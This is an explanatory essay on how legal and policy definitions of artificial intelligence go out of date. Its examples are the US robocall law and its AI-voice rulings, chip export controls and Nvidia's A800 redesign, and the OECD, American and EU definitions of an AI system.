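# How changing meanings of "artificial intelligence" make laws and safety commitments go out of date

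## How definitions set the scope of a rule, and how they go out of date

Laws, company policies and voluntary pledges on artificial intelligence (AI) set out which systems they cover in a scope clause, which nearly always relies on a definition elsewhere in the same document. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) distinguishes the scope clause ("this regulation applies to AI") from the definition ("AI means"). The document's duties apply only to systems that meet the definition. Even a sensible requirement to test systems before release has no effect if the definition covers only systems that nobody builds any more.

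In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act so that copyright owners would receive money when people made digital copies of music. Digital copying then meant digital tape, and the drafters wrote the Act for tape. Copying later moved to the internet, and Bennett Moses (2007) pointed out in *Recurring Dilemmas* that the Act brought copyright owners nothing for the vast amount of copying there. There was no real reason to repeal the Act, but Congress would have needed a new one to get copyright owners paid for internet copying.

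Lawyers call a rule under-inclusive if it misses cases its makers meant to reach, and over-inclusive if it catches cases they did not. Bennett Moses illustrates both errors with an old classroom example, the rule "no vehicles in the park". If the rule's purpose is peace and clean air, it has no reason to exclude an imaginary "bubble car" that makes no noise or fumes and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, but the bubble car is still a vehicle and so is banned. The rule may also allow a loud, dirty "hover car", because it flies above the park instead of driving through it. Most rules have both faults to some degree, often because their drafters accepted a loose fit in exchange for words that are easy to apply. New technology later makes the fit worse than the one they accepted.

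Careful drafting can resolve only some doubts about what a definition covers. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart observed that "vehicle" clearly includes a working car, but that bicycles and roller skates are doubtful cases. A legislator can settle such cases by listing what counts. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann pointed out that no definition can provide in advance for everything that might happen. If a finch spontaneously exploded, for example, we might no longer be sure it was a finch. Bennett Moses argues that unforeseen technology raises Waismann's problem, which is outside the drafter's control.

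In the United States, federal agencies often decided how a law applied to cases that legislators had not foreseen. The Supreme Court weakened the agencies' authority to interpret statutes in its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, so the words that legislators choose now matter more. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), Aspen Digital's handbook for legislators, gives the decision in its introduction as a reason why they "urgently need support".

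### A label that has moved

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding proposal of August 1955, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). In it, four researchers asked to hold a summer study at Dartmouth College the following year, based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can "be so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". The proposed topics included language, abstraction, self-improvement and "neuron nets", the forerunners of the neural networks behind most current AI. The researchers described their problem as building a machine that behaves in ways that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Dahlke (2024), in *A.I. go by many names*, classes this wording as "humanistic", meaning that it takes human intelligence as the standard.

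The field soon narrowed, as the historian Thomas Haigh describes in *Between the Booms*, a column in Communications of the ACM. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the leading approaches used logic and symbols rather than statistics. In 1969 Marvin Minsky, one of the four proposers, published a book with Seymour Papert on the limits of simple neural networks, and by the 1980s AI textbooks had dropped neural networks altogether. In business, AI then meant expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by specialists. After the market for expert systems collapsed, companies kept building much the same thing in the 1990s but called it "business logic". According to *AI By Any Other Name* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 2005), it had become apparent that the best way to kill a product was to call it "AI".

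Neural networks, meanwhile, came back as machine learning, the general term for techniques that infer patterns from large data sets. Lecture slides by Haigh describe an AI "brand" that covered only symbolic methods from the 1970s to the 1990s and has since flipped. By 2025, people equated AI almost exclusively with machine learning, according to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025). A typical AI program from 1985 and one from 2025 would have almost no techniques in common.

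In 2021, researchers at Stanford coined "foundation model" for a model trained on massive amounts of data and adaptable to many tasks. ChatGPT came out in 2022 and made "generative AI", which produces text or images, the ordinary meaning of "AI". The next term was "agent", which was already in use in the field. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig had built their standard 1995 textbook around "intelligent agents", and they counted even a thermostat as an agent of the lowest class. Consumer Federation of America (2025) listed "agentic AI" among the things people may mean by AI, and under that heading it included companies that automatically set a personal price for each shopper from data such as location and browsing history.

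Part of this drift is called the AI effect, in which people stop calling a task AI once machines do it reliably. This happened with chess and the reading of printed characters. John McCarthy, another of the Dartmouth proposers, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". Schuett thinks legislators need not worry about the effect, because it changes what people generally call AI but not a specific legal definition. That is right for a statute with a good definition of its own, but less reassuring where a text has none or the official applying it relies on ordinary usage. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which city employees did not class licence plate readers, or software that matches a suspect's picture against jail photographs, as AI or machine learning. Those employees would have had to know which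 systems a new AI law covered.

Marketing can also broaden what gets called AI. O'Shaughnessy (2022) notes in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* that companies market some products as AI even though their own engineers would call them "classic statistical methods".

### Kinds of definition

A technique-based definition identifies AI by how people build it. The EU's 2021 draft covered software made with "one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I". Such a clause is easy to apply because developers know which methods they used. Schuett rates it well on precision but questions whether today's methods will still be in use later. Harm also doesn't follow technique very closely. In 2020, British regulators used an algorithm to derive school grades from teachers' assessments and historical data, and the outcry led senior officials to resign. O'Shaughnessy points out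 that the algorithm used decades-old statistical methods, so a definition limited to modern deep learning would have missed it.

Other drafters define AI by comparing machines with people. Section 238(g) of the American defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, the source of the first legal definition of AI in Congress, includes any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human". O'Shaughnessy considers this comparison useful because it still applies when techniques change. But it is vague, because a court would first have to settle what human thinking is. The comparison is one of five alternative definitions in section 238(g), another of which names machine learning.

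A function-based definition covers systems according to what they do or what people use them for, regardless of the techniques used to build them. The 2019 definition from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Critics usually say such definitions are too broad. For example, a program that plays a video game fits the OECD's wording but doesn't need to be regulated.

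A capability-based definition classifies a model by what it can do. The EU AI Act, which grew out of the 2021 draft, defines a general-purpose AI model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Schuett expected capabilities to make precise and durable definitions, but his examples were mostly yes-or-no matters, such as whether a machine can physically handle objects. "Competently" and "a wide range" are matters of degree, and Schuett himself doubted that anyone could define general intelligence tightly enough for a statute. The term "capability-based" is also used in a different sense. O'Shaughnessy applies it to the OECD's wording because that wording lists the kinds of output a system can produce. A simple program that recommends films fits the OECD's wording even if it is good at nothing else, and regulators can establish that it fits without testing its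 abilities.

Testing a model's abilities is laborious, so some rules use a numerical threshold instead. A compute threshold is based on the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. The EU AI Act has one for general-purpose models. Aspen Digital likens this approach to that of the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets its threshold for the largest online platforms at 45 million monthly users. Such a number is a proxy, an easily measured substitute for what the rule is meant to regulate.

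Finally, a rule can define its scope by use or risk. Europe's data protection authorities defined facial recognition in 2012 as the automatic processing of images of faces "for identification, authentication/verification or categorisation of those individuals". Schuett recommends such definitions to legislators worried about a particular practice, and he argued that the EU's 2021 draft already largely worked this way. In his view, the draft's general definition of AI was an "empty shell", and its scope really came from two annexes, the list of techniques and a list of high-risk uses.

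He favours combining elements, and offers as a model a regulation of facial recognition for law enforcement "based on supervised learning", meaning training with labelled examples. Combining elements reduces over-inclusion, but it also adds a condition that can fail. If a supplier found a way to train without labels, its system would fall outside the rule even though the police were still using it to scan the same faces.

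Drafters rarely write a definition of AI from scratch. Aspen Digital traces almost every legal definition to one of four source texts, and legislative staff told it that bills often reuse the wording wholesale, even where their goals differ. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and similarly found that most official definitions go back to the OECD and, through it, to Russell and Norvig's textbook. A weakness in a source text can therefore appear in laws on quite different subjects.

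### What researchers and policy documents mean by AI

Krafft and colleagues compared the definitions of AI that researchers favour with those in policy documents. In 2019 they ran two surveys, one of 98 AI researchers and one of 86, recruited mainly through mailing lists. They also read 40 English-language documents from an international inventory of AI ethics guidelines. To compare the two sets of definitions, they used a scheme from Russell and Norvig that sorts definitions by whether they measure machines against humans or against an ideal of rationality, and by whether they concern thinking or behaviour.

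In the first survey, only 18 researchers wrote out a definition, and 13 of them (72%) referred to an ideal rather than to people. This evidence is weak because the sample was small and the two coders initially agreed on only 56% of the answers. When respondents were asked directly in the second survey, 65% preferred an example definition of the ideal type, and 66% chose an ideal-type category as the most important for characterising AI. By contrast, 57% of the definitions in the documents emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

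Krafft and colleagues conclude that researchers favour definitions based on technical functionality, while policy-makers favour ones that compare machines with people. The evidence about researchers is fair, but the evidence about policy-makers is indirect, because the documents studied included ethics guidelines, which are not statutes, and came from companies and campaign groups as well as governments. A cruder check, counting definitions that contain the word "human", gave 28% for researchers and 62% for the documents. But that check would count the OECD's 2019 definition as comparing machines with people because it contains the phrase "human-defined objectives", and Krafft and colleagues recommend that definition to policy-makers.

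The same researchers agreed fairly well about actual products. Without being given a definition, 93% classed the voice assistant Siri as AI and 80% classed licence plate readers as AI, the technology that city employees had left out. Only the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, divided them, with 60% classing it as AI. Krafft and colleagues worried that definitions based on human likeness suit hypothetical machines and would draw attention away from systems already in use. Such definitions could still lead people to overlook licence plate readers, but the machines they suit are no longer only hypothetical, since chatbots now converse, write and program.

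In this survey, "functionality" is an ideal-type category that covers ways of reasoning as well as results, so it differs from function in a function-based legal definition. One of the survey's sample definitions, from Google, describes AI as programming that "learns and adapts". A program that refuses loans by fixed rules does neither, so it falls outside Google's definition, but a function-based law could cover it because it makes decisions. The survey cannot show that researchers would endorse such a law, but a legal definition does not have to follow theirs. Slides for a task force of the Colorado General Assembly describe the gap between legal and technical definitions as intentional.

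### Four ways a text goes out of date

Sometimes a term stays the same while its meaning changes. Sun and colleagues trace this in the word "model". In 2022 the OECD described an AI model as a representation of a system's environment that the system uses before it acts. By 2024 it described a model as a core component that turns inputs into outputs. Sun and colleagues attribute such shifts to changes in the prevailing technology rather than deliberate refinement. A rule that relies on the older meaning and places every duty on whoever builds the system around the model fits badly once the model itself produces the decisions.

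A new technique can also replace the one named in a law, as internet copying replaced digital tape. If a legislature had regulated "expert systems" in 1985, defining them as programs that apply encoded rules, its statute would now cover a good deal of routine business software but not today's chatbots.

Outdated numerical thresholds are harder to notice, because their text remains clear. A compute threshold works as long as training computation tracks what a model can do. If engineers learn to get the same ability from less computation, equally capable models will fall below the threshold. Other proxies can also last long after the reason for them has gone. Under a California statute of 1872, the child of a wife living with a husband who was not impotent was "indisputably presumed to be legitimate", at a time when there was little better evidence of paternity. Courts were hearing blood-test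 evidence by the 1930s, but the legislature did not let such tests rebut the presumption until 1980.

In all these cases the technology or the language changes for reasons unrelated to the rule, but a regulated party can also choose a label to avoid a rule. Bennett Moses contrasts the inventor of a tax loophole, who deliberately rearranges a client's conduct so that the law does not cover it, with the builders of railways, who had no such aim. Expert systems were renamed business logic because of fashion, but the change shows how easily a technology can be relabelled. Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition system on up to three billion images, made an argument of this type when regulators accused it of violating privacy. It described its algorithm and its database of facial data as separate components, which would make the algorithm a neutral tool. Clearview went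 on operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case is a clear example of the tactic but weaker evidence that it works.

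## Robocalls and computer exports: two older American rules

The main American law against robocalls, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), dates from 1991. Under the text in the U.S. Code (2011), a caller needs prior express consent to make a non-emergency call "using any automatic telephone dialing system or an artificial or prerecorded voice" to an emergency line, a cellphone or certain other numbers. The ban applies if a call uses either the dialing equipment or the voice. A separate provision on home landlines mentions only the voice.

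Congress defined the dialing system, usually called an autodialer, by a mechanism inside it, but didn't define "artificial voice". Thirty years later, the autodialer definition didn't cover most of the equipment that people complained about, while "artificial voice" still covered machines that weren't sold in 1991.

### Autodialers and Facebook's login alerts

Under the Act, an autodialer is equipment that can dial telephone numbers and can also "store or produce" them "using a random or sequential number generator". A random generator makes numbers up and a sequential one counts through them in order, so neither needs a list of real customers. This is a technique-based definition, although it has nothing to do with AI.

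The definition reached the Supreme Court through a dispute over a Facebook security feature that let users ask for a text message whenever someone tried to log in to their account from a new device. Noah Duguid received these texts although he had never had a Facebook account, and he couldn't make them stop. He sued, arguing that Facebook's system was an autodialer because it stored numbers in a database and texted them automatically. Facebook replied that its system used no random or sequential number generator. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with Duguid.

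In *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the phrase about the number generator applied to both verbs, "store" and "produce", or only to "produce". Duguid argued that it applied only to "produce", which would make any machine that stored numbers and then dialed them an autodialer. The Court ruled unanimously for Facebook. It reasoned that a modifier at the end of a series normally applies to the whole series, and that here the two verbs shared a single object, "telephone numbers to be called". The comma before "using" also supported this reading. Duguid relied on a rule that attaches a modifier to the nearest phrase before it, but that phrase was "telephone numbers to be called", so the rule didn't support his reading.

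The Court also looked at why Congress had objected to autodialers. Machines that dialed at random could reach emergency lines, and machines that dialed in sequence could tie up every line at a business with consecutive numbers. A definition limited to number generators fits those harms. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that Duguid's reading would "take a chainsaw" to a problem for which Congress had chosen a scalpel, Law & Crime reported. His reading would have covered virtually every modern cellphone, since phones store numbers and can dial them.

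Duguid argued that number generators were a "senescent technology" and that a definition limited to them would soon be useless. The Court answered that, whether or not this was true, judges could not rewrite the Act to update it. Shanor, in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*, also described the generators as obsolescent.

The decision excluded dialers that only store numbers and call them automatically, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) explained to its clients. A company can therefore have such a machine call a whole list of customers without the machine counting as an autodialer under the Act. Whether this makes the rule under-inclusive depends on what one takes the Act's purpose to be. List dialers don't call hospital lines at random, so the rule still fits the narrow harms the Court described. But they do make many unwanted calls, and Duguid argued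 that the Act was meant to protect people's privacy from those calls too.

### AI voices and the 2024 ruling

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in an AI-generated version of President Biden's voice. It suggested that they skip the primary and "save" their votes for the general election, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the TCPA, had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls two months earlier. On February 8 it released *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), a ruling confirming that the words "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover current AI technologies that generate human voices.

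The commissioners reasoned that cloned voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". They cited a 2023 Ninth Circuit decision that described an artificial voice as including a humanlike sound "originated by artificial intelligence". Attorneys general from 26 states supported the ruling, and no commenter opposed its conclusions.

The FCC judges whether a voice is artificial by where the sound comes from, not by how it seems to the listener, so the Act covers a perfect imitation as well as a crude one. A listener may be unable to tell a good clone from a living person, which is why the New Hampshire call was dangerous. If the Act covered only voices that sounded artificial, more calls would have fallen outside it as cloning improved.

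The commissioners also refused in advance to make an exception for any business that might claim its AI system was equivalent to a live agent and that its calls therefore weren't robocalls. They relied on their own 2020 ruling about soundboards, which are systems that let a human operator choose recorded clips to play during a call. That ruling held that an operator's presence did not cancel the ban on starting a call with a recorded voice.

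The 2024 ruling took effect on release and required no new legislation. Callers who use AI voices need consent unless an exemption applies, and they must identify who is responsible for the call. If the message contains advertising, they must also offer a way to opt out. The FCC acknowledged that some of these calls might neither deceive nor annoy anyone, but let the person being called decide whether to accept them.

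The two terms can look odd in combination. If a company's employees call cellphones from a stored list, using equipment with no number generator, and do the talking themselves, the calls fall outside both terms. If the company replaces the employees with an AI voice, it needs consent, although the dialing equipment is the same. National Law Review described a May 2026 case in which the court dismissed a claim under the landline provision because the only voice on the call besides the plaintiff's was a live salesman's. That provision requires an artificial or recorded voice, whether or not the caller used an autodialer.

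### What McLaughlin changed

An agency's ruling gives less certainty than it did in February 2024. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025), until 2025 seven federal appeals courts had held that trial courts must follow the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA. They reasoned that a trial judge who ignored an FCC order would be treating it as invalid, and the Hobbs Act gives appeals courts the exclusive power to decide whether an FCC order is valid.

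The Supreme Court rejected that view by six votes to three on June 20, 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation* (2025), trial courts hearing civil enforcement cases must work out a statute's meaning for themselves, while giving the agency's reading "appropriate respect". Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp* explains that, under the majority's reading of the Hobbs Act, a judge who disagrees with the FCC decides only whether the defendant in that case is liable under the correct reading of the law, and does not declare the FCC's order invalid.

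So courts do not have to follow the 2024 ruling on AI voices, but they may well reach the same result. Five days after *McLaughlin*, TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025) argued that there was "no viable legal argument" that an AI-generated call is not artificial. A system that makes up its replies during the conversation might not count as "prerecorded", but the Act bans calls that use an artificial *or* a prerecorded voice, so winning that point would not help the caller.

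This is a prediction by lawyers, and the litigation over the fake Biden call doesn't settle it. National Law Review reports that two companies asked a court in New Hampshire to dismiss the suit against them, arguing that they had not initiated the calls and that political calls to landlines need no consent. Neither argument was about whether the voice was artificial. The judge let the case continue in March 2025, three months before *McLaughlin*.

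Text messages give a better idea of what can happen when courts interpret the TCPA without the FCC. In January 2026, in *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, the Ninth Circuit held that a text is a "call" under the robocall ban. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026) reports that the court reasoned from the plain language, without deferring to the FCC, because a call is an attempt to communicate by telephone. A month later, a federal court in Georgia dismissed a claim over texts, saying that the words should have the meaning they had when Congress passed the Act, "prior to the invention of text messages" (quoted in Mondaq's *TCPA Tracker*, 2026).

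The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, then became the first appeals court after *McLaughlin* to decide whether a different part of the Act, the right to sue over calls to numbers on the do-not-call list, covers texts. It held that it doesn't. One of its reasons, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Seventh Circuit to Issue First Appellate Decision Holding That Text Messages* (2026), was that Congress had amended another part of the same section in 2018 to cover text messages and could have done so here. An amendment that updated one provision thus became evidence against reading another broadly. The two appeals courts' decisions don't strictly conflict, because they interpret different provisions. But Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Telephone Calls”* warns that courts may now decide, one by one, questions that people used to treat as settled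 by FCC rulings.

The robocall rule would probably cover AI voices even under the Georgia court's approach. Nobody could clone a voice convincingly in 1991, but machines could already read text aloud, and "artificial voice" was a natural name for their output.

*Howard* may have opened a different gap. The case also involved a video attached to a text, and the Ninth Circuit held that the voice restrictions apply only when a call begins with the recorded message. Backman and Taub (2026), in *"You Had Me at Hello"–Not at Playback*, note that this appears to be the first appeals decision to state that limit so clearly. A campaign could try to avoid the restrictions by having a person say hello before an AI voice takes over. The FCC's 2024 ruling weighs against that tactic, but a court would no longer have to follow it.

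### How much of the difference comes from the wording

There is a good case that Congress should have left the number generator out of its definition of an autodialer, but the same definition might have lasted if the Supreme Court had agreed with the Ninth Circuit. It would then have continued to cover list dialers, along with almost every cellphone in the country. List dialers fell outside it because the Court chose the narrower of two readings and declined to let the Act's privacy purpose outweigh the grammar of the definition.

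Reading for plain meaning had the opposite effect on "artificial." The word has a broad ordinary sense, so a judge who declines to update the statute can still apply it to a new machine. The precise phrase about number generators gave such a judge no basis for covering new machines. But using an ordinary word does not always settle whether a law covers a later invention, as the disagreement over "call" shows. It helps most when the word's ordinary sense in the year of enactment was already broad enough to include the invention.

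The FCC has also kept the voice rule current, but an agency can narrow a rule as easily as extend it. In September 2026 it invited comments on a petition from the Club for Growth, a conservative political group, to let political callers use artificial or recorded voices in calls to cellphones without consent. Rouzer (2026), writing for a consumer organization that opposes the petition, reports in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* that callers would be limited to three calls in 30 days and would have to stop within ten days of a request. Rouzer objects that the limit would mean little because many campaigns and committees could each make three calls.

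ABC News reported in October that the Club for Growth considers the present rules outdated and wants political speech treated like calls about deliveries and doctors' appointments. The group has petitioned for a waiver, so it doesn't need to show that AI voices aren't artificial. If the FCC agreed, the definition would stay the same but cover fewer calls in practice.

Other proposed changes would name AI in the law. In September 2024, the FCC published a proposed rule on AI-generated calls and texts. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* lists two bills in the Congress that began in 2025. One would require robocallers to disclose when AI is imitating a human, and the other would give the FCC explicit authority to apply standards to systems that send AI-generated voice messages. Meanwhile, the FCC has changed what callers must do without redefining either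 term. According to *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, rules due to take effect on November 25, 2026 let callers treat a request to stop one category of informational call as applying only to that category.

### "Neural computers" and the A800 chip

Export controls can also define a machine either by its type or by what it can do. The US Commerce Department keeps a list of goods that exporters need a licence to send to certain countries. The technical details below are the commonly reported ones and are worth checking against the published rules before relying on them.

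One old entry on the list covers "neural computers", which are, roughly, devices whose hardware imitates neurons by changing the strength and number of the connections between its components in response to earlier data. Despite its name, the entry does not cover the machines behind modern AI. Such hardware never became the main way to build neural networks. Developers train them mostly on graphics processors, which are chips that do a lot of ordinary arithmetic at once. The network exists in software, and training changes connection strengths stored as numbers in memory while the chip's wiring stays the same.

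When the department restricted China's access to AI chips in October 2022, it used performance figures instead. The new entry covered only chips that reached both of its limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800. This score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second for the rate at which the chip could exchange data with other chips.

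The A100, then a leading AI chip from the American company Nvidia, could perform 624 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gave it a processing score of 624 × 8 = 4,992. Its transfer rate was 600 gigabytes per second, so the chip reached both limits. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800. This chip had the same processing score, but Nvidia had cut its transfer rate to 400 gigabytes per second, a third below the limit. Exporters could therefore sell it without a licence under the new entry.

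The slower connection was a drawback for training large models, because developers train them on many chips at once and the chips must constantly exchange results. But each A800 could still do as much arithmetic as an A100. The second condition gave Nvidia an easier way to avoid the rule than making a weaker processor. An extra condition creates the same weakness in Schuett's model rule on facial recognition.

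The department fixed the rule in October 2023 by dropping the transfer rate. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence, so the A800 came under control about a year after it appeared. The department also added a test of performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. Without this test, a supplier could have split a powerful design into several small chips that each scored under 4,800. The new limits also covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sold mainly to gamers.

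The department could make this repair quickly because it could amend its own list, whereas the Supreme Court had left the autodialer definition for Congress to change. Nvidia still continued its redesigns, making another chip for China, the H20, with a processing score of about 2,370 but very fast memory, which suits it to running models that are already trained. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20, but that summer it agreed to grant licences. Legislators who later set compute thresholds for AI models faced a similar measurement problem.

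By January 2026 the department would also consider, case by case, applications to sell China some more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200. The H200 is well above the 4,800 limit and remained controlled. As with the proposed waiver for political robocalls, officials could change what the rule did in practice without rewriting the definition.

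## The OECD, American and European definitions of an AI system

The robocall and chip rules each had a definition written for one purpose. Laws that cover AI in general more often borrow their definitions, in many cases from the text that the OECD adopted in May 2019 and revised in November 2023. By then, the US Congress had copied the 2019 version into a statute, and the EU was about to base its AI Act on the revised version.

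### The OECD's wording of 2019 and 2023

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a set of non-binding principles, prepared with help from more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions and other bodies. It defined an AI system as any machine-based system that works towards "human-defined objectives" and can influence "real or virtual environments" through its predictions, recommendations or decisions. It added that AI systems operate with varying levels of autonomy.

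This definition names no technique and leaves out the word "intelligence". Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, takes the omission as a sign that the drafters knew how hard intelligence is to define. Read literally, the definition covers even a thermostat, which decides when to switch on the heating to reach a temperature that a person has set. That breadth did little harm in voluntary principles, but it matters more in a law with penalties.

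In 2023, the OECD replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives" in its definition. In its clause-by-clause explanation, the OECD counts an objective as explicit if a developer programs it directly, and implicit if it follows from rules that people set or if the system learns it. For example, a self-driving car may be programmed only to obey traffic rules, but obeying them serves the unstated objective of protecting lives. ChatGPT learned its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback.

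In *OECD Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in Aspen Digital's handbook, Custis writes that "human-defined" had also become awkward because people may not define every objective of an AI agent. In one training method from the AI company Anthropic, AI models supervise the development of another model, and people contribute only general written principles. But Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the handbook's entry on the revision, finds "implicit objectives" unclear and objects that the new text no longer mentions people.

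The OECD's definition also used to say that systems "make" predictions, but it now says that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The OECD uses "inference" to mean computing an output by passing an input through a model. For example, a program that recognises objects in photographs makes an inference when it passes the pixels through a neural network and produces a label.

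Mitchell has three objections to "infers". In ordinary English, the word suggests thought. Many systems that people call AI do not infer in either the ordinary or the technical sense. Examples are ELIZA, an early chatbot that followed written rules, and Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Finally, the word describes a machine-learning model, which is often only one part of an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, can also include hand-designed rules and algorithms. She also argues that the definition covers a traditional weather forecast computed from the equations of physics, which few people would call AI.

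The OECD's explanation partly answers the point about Deep Blue, because it counts rules as well as data among a system's inputs. On that reading a chess computer does infer, but so does much ordinary software, which means the word "infers" excludes very little. A narrower meaning would leave out well-known AI programs. The EU later ran into the same difficulty.

The OECD added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the principles apply to generative AI. It considers text and images technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, so in its view the 2019 wording already covered ChatGPT. It changed "real" environments to "physical" ones because virtual environments are real too. It also added that systems differ in how much they adapt after release. For example, a recommendation service may learn a user's tastes.

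The OECD also revised the sentence on autonomy to compare different systems, because the earlier phrase "operate with varying levels" of autonomy could suggest that a single system's autonomy rises and falls over time. The OECD had meant that some systems are more autonomous than others.

The OECD made these changes ahead of a full review of the principles, which it completed in 2024. It did so partly to align its definition with rules then under negotiation, including those of the EU and Japan. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act a month after the changes.

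### Two American definitions

Section 238(g) of the American defence authorization act became law in August 2018, nine months before the OECD adopted its text. It has five alternatives, and a system that meets any one of them is AI:

- a system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that learns from experience and improves when given data
- a system that solves tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action"
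- a system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task
- a system designed to act rationally, including an "intelligent software agent"

Aspen Digital attributes this breadth to the section's purpose. The Department of Defense needed a shared vocabulary for planning and buying AI across its many branches, and Congress wanted a senior official to oversee the work. An overly broad definition does limited damage there, since it mainly puts more projects under one official. The same breadth would impose a much heavier burden in a law that required every covered company to carry out tests. The definition also begins with "In this section", so it applies elsewhere only if another law or order adopts it.

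Congress wrote its second definition, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. It copied the OECD's main sentence almost word for word but replaced the sentence on autonomy with a description of how AI systems work: they perceive environments, abstract these perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to formulate options. According to Trincado Castán, the OECD's expert group had considered these elements, but the OECD left them out of its own definition.

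The extra sentence may make the American version narrower than the original. Suppose doctors write down several hundred rules for diagnosing infections and a programmer turns them into software. The software makes recommendations for an objective that people have defined, which is enough to meet the OECD's 2019 wording. But people built its model without automated analysis, so it would not qualify if a court treated the extra sentence as a list of requirements. It could still qualify if the court treated the sentence as a general description of AI.

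Both definitions appear in later laws and policies. Nathan Walker, writing in the same handbook, counts six executive orders by Presidents Biden and Trump between 2023 and 2025 that use the definition in section 9401(3), and says that several states have adopted similar wording. But the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum on AI from the White House budget office, use the definition in section 238(g).

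The United States has two valid definitions of AI. Walker calls the references to section 238(g) incorrect because he regards it as outdated, but Congress has not repealed it, and an agency that applies it because a later law or memorandum refers to it is following its instructions. The problem is that two federal documents can both regulate "artificial intelligence" but cover different software.

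### Europe's list of techniques

The European Commission tried to narrow the OECD's definition when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft covered software that could generate outputs for human-defined objectives, but only if developers had built it with a technique listed in an annex. The draft included "content" among the outputs more than two years before the OECD added it.

The annex, headed *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, had three groups. One was machine learning, "using a wide variety of methods including deep learning". Another was logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems. The last group was "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". (Bayesian estimation means updating a probability as evidence comes in.)

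Technology companies and trade associations, including Intel and IBM, were prominent among the critics who thought the draft too broad. These critics objected mainly to the statistical group. Almost any program may use some statistics or search for the best of several options, so the list hardly separated AI from other software. Trincado Castán reports estimates of compliance costs from about €5,000 to €400,000, though researchers disputed these figures.

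This objection to the definition was sound, but it overstated the practical effect, because most of the draft's duties applied only to high-risk uses. A spreadsheet that fitted a trend line to ice-cream sales would have counted as AI, but its owner would not have had to do anything. The broad definition would have mattered in areas such as lending and recruitment, where simple statistical methods can also harm people.

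Other critics thought the draft too narrow. A closed list covers only the techniques its drafters know about, so a new method could fall outside it. Developers also have a reason to choose or look for an unlisted technique, even if the resulting product does the same thing. Under the opposing principle, which lawyers call technology neutrality, a law should not name or favour a particular technology. Some of these critics wanted the Act to cover automated decisions in general, and some suggested calling it a "Software Act". The European AI Forum raised the option of a clause extending the Act to any software with effects equivalent to those of the listed techniques.

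The two complaints are compatible, because the list covered most of statistics but left out methods that nobody had yet invented. The draft allowed the Commission to add similar techniques by delegated act, a procedure for changing specified details of an EU law without passing a new one. But the Commission could do this only after somebody had noticed the new technique.

The list has not gone out of date in the way critics predicted. The annex named deep learning, which today's chatbots and coding agents rely on, so a lawyer applying the 2021 draft in 2026 could easily show that they are AI systems. The critics' concern was reasonable, but so far the stronger objection has been that the list covered too much.

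The Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states, deleted the annex in late 2022. It kept machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches in the definition, but moved logistic regression, Bayesian estimation and search into recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. It also introduced the idea that an AI system "infers" how to achieve its objectives.

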